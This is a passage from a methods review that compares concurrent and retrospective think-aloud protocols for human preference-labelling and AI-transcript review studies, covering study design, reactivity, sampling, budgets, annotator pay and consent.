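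*PERSONAJUDGE* acknowledges that its accounts "may partially rationalize rather than transcribe the original decision process". One way to investigate this would be to replace the accounts with reasons that a language model writes for each of an annotator's example labels. If the predictions stayed just as good, the benefit of the accounts might come mostly from having any plausible reason beside the label. If the predictions got worse, the annotators' own words would contain something useful that the model couldn't guess, although this might still be an annotator's general standard rather than a memory of the decision.

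### Comparisons missing from the study

No group in *PERSONAJUDGE* thought aloud while judging, so the study can't show whether retrospective accounts are more useful than concurrent ones. The narration may also have changed some of the labels the models were meant to predict, but the study can't detect this because it had no group that judged the items without expecting to narrate.

The annotators didn't label any items a second time either. The researchers note that a delayed repeat would have shown the highest accuracy a model could reasonably reach. An accuracy of 58% would be fairly good if annotators repeated only 70% of their answers, but poor if they repeated 95%. The 68% from the small repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is only a rough guide, because that test used different items and a different scale.

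Finally, the researchers did not formally measure workload. They say that narrating was demanding and suggest that future studies use a standard questionnaire such as NASA-TLX, on which people rate mental demand, effort and frustration. Tired annotators might give shorter accounts in later batches or repeat the same few reasons, which would make their criteria look more stable than they are.

### Other recent designs

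Replays are still unusual in labelling research, and the closest recent datasets mostly come from other tasks. These datasets differ in delay, choice of moments and question wording.

*NARRATE* (Yousefi Zadeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) recorded 35 experienced drivers and driving instructors on public roads in Brisbane. Drivers explained a manoeuvre in the car once it was over and it was safe to talk, or after the drive, when they watched a 15-second clip of it. The later explanations were longer (a median of 19 words, compared with 13), but this doesn't show that the replay improved memory, because the researchers mostly replayed events that drivers had explained too briefly or not at all, and asked up to four questions about each, including why the driver had acted and what could have happened otherwise. The clip also showed about five seconds of what followed the manoeuvre, so drivers could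 explain a decision in light of its result. A replay of a preference comparison can avoid this by stopping when the annotator clicks on their choice.

The team left out events that drivers couldn't recall, along with mistimed tags and irrelevant answers. This makes sense for a dataset meant to train automated vehicles to explain their actions, but in a study of how annotators think, it would remove the evidence of forgetting.

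The delay was much longer in *Seamless Interaction* (2025), a dataset of recorded interactions between two people. Trained annotators marked conspicuous moments in each recording. About 24 hours after the interaction, and never more than 36, the participants came back to watch those moments, label what had been going on in their minds and explain their behaviour. They could skip a moment if they had nothing to report. The trained annotators then labelled the same moments as observers. A labelling study could borrow this step by asking a second annotator to guess the first one's reasons from the replay. If the guesses closely matched the first annotator's accounts, those accounts would contain little that an outsider couldn't infer, which was Nisbett and Wilson's complaint.

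Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026), in *Attune*, asked people about much smaller events. Participants watched video from two robots while an eye tracker recorded when their gaze moved from one camera view to another. They then replayed some of these shifts, said why they had left one view and why they had gone to the other, and rated their confidence. To limit forgetting, the software chose shifts only from the last five minutes of the session. Confidence ratings would be easy to add to a labelling study, though a confident account can still be false. The questions are risky because they assume that each shift had a reason the person can report, and people remember little about where they looked.

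The largest of these collections, *CheXthought* (Sharma, Long and colleagues, 2026), uses concurrent accounts from 501 qualified and trainee radiologists in 71 countries, who spoke while they interpreted chest X-rays and traced the areas they were considering with the cursor. They produced 103,592 accounts, with medians of 117 words and 5.3 minutes. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, judging and narrating together took five and a half to six minutes on average, so speaking during the task isn't necessarily much quicker, although reading an X-ray is a different job from comparing two short responses. The radiologists had to be as comprehensive as possible, follow a framework for clinical reasoning and edit their transcripts before submitting them. These instructions suit a dataset meant to teach models good reasoning, but they make the accounts less like spontaneous thoughts.

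Written justifications are far shorter. The guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public set of preference comparisons, limited annotators to one or two sentences, and their justifications averaged 215 characters. Those in the previous version of the dataset, which had no such limit, averaged 483. The researchers found words associated with qualities such as correctness in a larger share of the earlier, longer justifications. Someone who counted those words without knowing about the limit might conclude that the newer annotators cared less about correctness, when they just had less room to mention it.

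## Choosing a method for a human feedback study

Few projects have the resources to narrate every label, as *PERSONAJUDGE* did, and many would learn more from another method. The choice depends mainly on what the researcher will do with the labels and how long each item takes.

Usability testing is a poor guide to choosing between concurrent and retrospective think-aloud. In *Practices and Challenges of Using Think-Aloud Protocols in Industry*, 61% of the practitioners who used think-aloud ran the concurrent form in almost every test, and 21% ran the retrospective form that often. Nearly half (48%) used think-aloud only to improve a design, so whether talking altered how people worked mattered little to them. Labels from a human feedback study may be used to train or evaluate a model, so it can do real damage if talking changes the labels.

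| If the study | Use | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| needs the labels as data | Retrospective | Annotators save each label before they talk about it |
| measures how long judgements take | Retrospective | Talking slows people down |
| involves dense or difficult reading | Retrospective | Reading and talking compete for attention |
| has annotators working in a second language | Retrospective | They can finish the task before they have to find words |
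| asks in what order annotators do things | Concurrent | Later accounts tend to leave out the middle steps |
| asks about passing doubts | Concurrent | People may forget a doubt once they have settled it |
| has items too long to replay | Concurrent | Narrating a replay can take several times as long as the task |

The evidence for these conditions is uneven. Many experiments show that talking slows people down, but the advice on second languages rests on a plausible suggestion that none of the studies described so far has tested. The first two conditions also assume that expecting to narrate doesn't change how annotators work, but it does for some of them.

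The conditions of a study can also favour different methods. A long technical answer is hard to read while talking, which favours retrospective think-aloud, but it is also slow to replay, which favours concurrent think-aloud.

### When an experiment on the labels is better

Neither concurrent nor retrospective think-aloud suits a study of influences that annotators don't notice. *SoK* (2026), a review of how people and AI models grade written legal answers, cites research showing that human grades rise with an answer's length, its legal jargon and the legibility of the handwriting. Graders also tend to give a grade closer to one they have already seen. A grader who gives a neatly written answer an extra mark would probably attribute it to the argument, whether the researcher asked during grading or afterwards.

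Changing a response's formatting and comparing the labels would show whether formatting sways annotators. *Judging the Judges* (2026) includes a test of this kind. Two people, one of them the paper's first author, chose between responses in 30 pairs built to differ in formatting. Five language models judged the same pairs, and four of them picked the formatted version almost every time, much more often than the two people did. Two people are too few to show how much people in general like formatting, but the test didn't require either of them to explain their choices.

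Experiments are also better for judgements that take a second or two, which may leave annotators with nothing to recall, and for estimating how large an influence is. But an experiment tests only the features a researcher thought to vary, and it can't show that one annotator takes "helpful" to mean "kind". Collecting a few think-aloud accounts beforehand can suggest what to vary.

### Short preference comparisons

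Suppose ten annotators each compare 100 pairs of responses, and the labels will train a reward model. Retrospective narration fits this study because each pair takes about a minute and the labels must stay usable. The annotators label in silence, save all 100 labels, and then narrate a replay of only their last ten pairs.

If the software shuffles the pairs separately for each annotator, each annotator's last ten are a random sample. Annotators finish labelling before they narrate, although those who know about the interview may still prepare for it. The drawback is that they may be tired by the last ten pairs. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues warn in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback* that tired annotators may give worse and less consistent labels, and that a fixed order would put the same items at a disadvantage every time. Spreading the 100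 pairs over several days would help, with the last ten at the start of a fresh session.

If the researcher wants to know when annotators change their minds, and can discard the labels, concurrent think-aloud would be the better choice. If the annotators are very practised and decide at a glance, the researcher would have reason to run an experiment.

### Harmful content

Retrospective think-aloud can prolong annotators' exposure to disturbing material, because after labelling a threat or a description of abuse, they see it again in the replay and are asked to dwell on it. For the harmlessness items in *PERSONAJUDGE*, narration raised the average time an annotator spent with each conversation from about one minute to six. The researchers did not measure distress, and most of those conversations were probably milder than what content moderators see.

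For severe material, a short account from memory is the safest design. After the annotator saves the label, the software hides the text, and the researcher must immediately ask what the annotator was thinking. The researcher has to accept a less detailed account than one given during a replay. Annotators should be able to skip any item without giving a reason. The people who transcribe and code the accounts need the same protection, since they will hear the material described.

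A normal replay would be acceptable for mild content, such as spam or ordinary rudeness. If the study depends on knowing exactly which phrase swayed the annotator's judgement, a concurrent think-aloud on a few items may be better, because the annotator reads the text only once. Thinking aloud does still make that one exposure longer.

### Experts grading long technical answers

In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) hired five experts to rank AI-written research reports. Ranking three reports on one question took 45 to 50 minutes. If narration took five times as long as judging, as it did in *PERSONAJUDGE*, narrating a full replay of one ranking would take about four hours.

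Pairs of experts in Hwang and colleagues' study agreed on only 55% of comparisons, which was low enough to need explaining. Their overall preferences followed different criteria. One expert's rankings tracked relevance and coverage most closely, while another put more weight on whether the citations supported the claims. Hwang and colleagues found these differences without asking the experts to think aloud. Instead, they had the experts rate each criterion separately, which raised the time per question to 90 minutes. However, the experts gave these ratings before their overall ranking, and analysing a preference can change it.

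A reasonable design for this case is to have experts grade in silence, mark the passages that matter to them as they read, and then talk only about those passages. *QEDBENCH* (2026) shows that experts will do the marking. Its 48 graders of mathematical proofs gave each proof a score, a written justification and a marked-up copy showing the errors. The study didn't use the marks to prompt later accounts, but they would work well for that because they point to something the grader noticed at the time.

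Concurrent think-aloud is preferable for studying what experts notice on a first reading. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, had ten scientists read AI answers to questions about their own papers and react aloud. In each two-hour session, the scientists first said whatever they noticed, then worked through a checklist of error types. Only one scientist noticed invented citation details without the checklist, after spotting a mistake in their own name. With the checklist, eight did according to the paper's table, but the text lists only five.

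The scientists were also taking a second look by then, so the checklist may not account for the whole difference. The open account should still come first, because a researcher who hands over the checklist first will learn what experts can find when directed to it, not what they would have noticed in ordinary work.

### Reviewing long AI agent transcripts

An AI agent's transcript lists the steps it took, such as searches, clicks and commands. An annotator may have to decide whether the result is right or where the agent went wrong. In *SearchAuditor* (2026), failed transcripts averaged 73 messages and about 65,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The researchers thought reading them in full was too slow, so they had a language model suggest where the errors might be for annotators to check.

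In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of people checking the work of a web-browsing agent. In the first two, which were exploratory, they encouraged participants to think aloud. The third compared two interfaces for speed and accuracy, so they dropped the requirement to talk, stopped timing when participants gave their verdict, and collected written reasons afterwards.

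The exploratory studies produced detail that labels lack. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the participants noticed. In the second study, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. That explanation is useful to a designer, although some participants may have come up with it only when they had to justify their verdict.

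Concurrent think-aloud on a small number of transcripts is the best choice for a first study of transcript review, because it captures steps that people omit when they describe their work in general terms. In *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), developers who supervised coding agents drew diagrams of their own process, and the researchers used observations and think-aloud recordings to fill in what the diagrams left out.

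If a study needs the labels as data, annotators should work in silence and cite the transcript steps behind each label, as they did in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026). The researcher can then replay only those steps. If the transcript takes only a minute or two to read, the researcher could replay all of it. When a language model has already highlighted likely errors, annotators will mostly talk about those, so a study of how people find errors unaided should turn the highlighting off.

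Some questions about transcript review can be answered without a retrospective think-aloud. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) traced 71 attempts at programming tasks in which an agent's code contained a hidden defect. In 23 of them, participants ran only generic checks, such as repeating the supplied example, which might not expose the defect. The messages and code alone showed where checking failed, but not why those participants felt satisfied.

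### Combining methods

The simplest mixed design is silent labelling for most items and narration for a sample, as in the preference study above. This keeps most labels free of any influence from talking.

A researcher who wants both concurrent and retrospective accounts can randomly assign annotators to talk either during the task or afterwards, and give both groups the same items. Asking one person for both is less informative, because they may see no point in repeating themselves. Using separate groups requires more annotators, since people differ in how much they say.

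Brief notes suit sessions that are too long to replay. The annotator types a few words when they notice something ("date wrong?") and explains the notes later. Notes should be optional and short, because writing them interrupts the task and requiring one for every item would make annotators look for something to write. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) avoids the interruption by using records the work produces anyway. It combines what ten developers asked a coding agent, what they did, and what they explained afterwards.

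### Measuring reactivity with a silent control group

Any of these designs can include a control group that labels the same items in silence and doesn't expect an interview. Annotators who narrate may differ from this group in how long they take, how often they choose "neutral" or how often they prefer the longer response. With random assignment and enough annotators, such differences are probably due to the method.

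Another option is to compare how often annotators agree. Suppose annotators in the silent group agree with one another on 63% of pairs. If annotators who narrate agree with the silent ones about as often, narration has probably changed few choices. If they agree with the silent ones on only 55% of pairs, it has probably changed some.

Having everyone label the same pairs twice, with half narrating the second time, is a more sensitive test, but it takes many comparisons. If the silent group answered differently on 32% of the repeats, as people did in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a study would need about 360 repeated comparisons in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 42% among narrators. Detecting a rise to 37% would take about 1,400 in each group. These numbers are correct only if every comparison is independent. Comparisons by the same annotator are usually related, so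 a real study would need more, and a small pilot could rule out only large effects.

Projects that reuse a public dataset can run an easier but cruder check by comparing their labels with the original ones. de Langis and colleagues found that annotators who uncovered blurred text with a mouse matched the original labels 59% of the time. The dataset's creators had reported 63% agreement between themselves and their annotators. The figures are close, which is mildly reassuring, but different people produced them under different conditions, so the gap between them isn't a reliable measure of the effect of blurring the text.

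### Which items to narrate

A random sample is the only simple way to estimate how common something is. If 30 of 100 randomly chosen accounts mention length, the true share is probably between 21% and 39%. With 20 accounts, the margin of error grows from 9 to about 20 percentage points. Both margins assume the accounts are independent, so they are too narrow if a few annotators supplied most of the accounts.

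Disputed items are better for learning why annotators disagree. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) used annotators' discussions of disputed labels to record why each person had chosen theirs. This is an easy way to find unclear guidelines, but by then the annotators have heard each other's arguments. To get accounts of the original judgements, a researcher should collect them before the discussion, using items on which earlier annotators disagreed.

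How a study defines a dispute also matters. Agreement among Hwang's experts rose from 55% to 83% when the researchers gave half credit to cases where only one of the two experts declared a tie. A sample of disputed items could therefore consist largely of near-ties, in which nobody felt strongly.

Slow items show where annotators put in effort, even when they all agreed, but the raw times need cleaning first. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), a study of scored conversations, the median response took 4.1 seconds and the longest more than 24 hours, presumably because someone walked away. Annotators' typical times ranged from 2.6 to 6.5 seconds. The researchers capped each annotator's times at that person's 95th percentile. When selecting slow items, it makes sense to compare each time with the annotator's usual pace and allow for the length of the text, because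 otherwise the sample will mostly contain long items and items labelled by slow readers.

If a study oversamples disputed or slow items, the accounts of those items need to be weighted before they are pooled with the others. Suppose 200 of 1,000 items are disputed, and a researcher collects accounts for 50 disputed items and 50 undisputed ones. Annotators mention safety in 60% of the accounts of disputed items and 20% of the rest. The simple average is 40%, but disputed items make up only a fifth of the dataset, so the correct estimate is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 20% = 28%.

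### A budget for 1,000 items

Averaged over its two tasks, *PERSONAJUDGE* recorded 57 seconds of judging and 292 seconds of narration per item. At those rates, 1,000 comparisons with one annotator each would take about 16 hours of judging and 81 hours of narration.

| Plan | Labelling | Narration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 16 hours | None | 16 hours |
| Narrate a random tenth | 16 hours | 8 hours | 24 hours |
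| Narrate everything | 16 hours | 81 hours | 97 hours |

Hwang and colleagues paid their experts $31 an hour on average. At that rate, annotators' time would cost about $740 if they narrated a tenth of the items and about $3,000 if they narrated all of them. Using three annotators per item would triple both figures. Training, recruitment and equipment cost extra.

Coding accounts can take longer than recording them. Wurgaft's team took about ten minutes to code each recording of an arithmetic game by hand. At that rate, one person would need 16 to 17 hours to code 100 accounts, about twice as long as it took to record them, and the project needs a second coder for at least some of the accounts. Preference accounts may be quicker or slower to code, so this estimate is rough.

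A project should base its narration budget on averages rather than medians. A few long accounts raised the average for helpfulness items well above the median, so a budget based on the median would fall short by about a quarter.

Other tasks take very different amounts of time. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), graduate students made 12 comparisons of AI-written code in about an hour, so 1,000 would take about 83 hours, not counting narration. Times also vary within one task. In *One note in three* (2026), clinicians checking AI-written medical notes settled findings in under 90 seconds when the evidence was in front of them, but took longest over one that required the whole transcript. A short pilot with each type of item would give a better estimate than a single average.

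### Consent, pay and monitoring

Annotators should know before they start what the researcher will record, who will hear it and how long the researcher will keep it. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, the researchers told annotators that taking part was voluntary, that they could withdraw without penalty and that the audio would stay confidential. The annotators were an in-house team at the researchers' institution, which can make it hard to refuse. Someone outside the annotators' chain of management could ask for consent instead, and keep the names of those who decline private.

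Consent should also cover later uses. An annotator who agrees to help with a study of guidelines hasn't agreed to let a model imitate their judgements. Removing names offers limited protection, because people can be recognised by their voice and by how they explain things. de Langis and colleagues warn that mouse records could also reveal who someone is. Deleting the audio after transcription and publishing only short extracts would reduce the risk.

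Pay has to cover the time annotators spend narrating. An annotator who earns $0.30 per comparison makes about $19 an hour at 57 seconds each, but would make only about $3 an hour if the same $0.30 also had to cover narration. Wan and colleagues recommend rewarding annotators for richer interpretations, which makes sense when the goal is to find new readings of a text. In a think-aloud study, a bonus for rich accounts would encourage people to invent reasons. It is better to pay by the hour, and to pay the same for "I don't remember" as for a detailed account.

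Managers could also use think-aloud records to assess the annotators who supplied them, and annotation software already collects similar information for this purpose. The dashboard in *ReactionBench* (2026) flags annotators for low effort, and the medical annotation tool in *CLR-voyance* (2026) measures effort by counting edits and keystrokes, including those in written reasons. De Langis and colleagues suggest flagging annotators as possibly unsure if they re-read repeatedly, and as possibly careless if they work unusually fast. But in their data, re-reading was more common among annotators who agreed with each other, so a manager who treated the re-reading flag as a warning might penalise careful people.

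Using the accounts and replays to monitor annotators would also spoil the research. Researchers need to hear admissions like "I got bored and picked the shorter one", and annotators are unlikely to make them if a supervisor might read the transcript. The project should promise in writing that accounts and replays won't affect anyone's pay, rating or future work, and should keep both from managers. It can check quality separately, using the labels.
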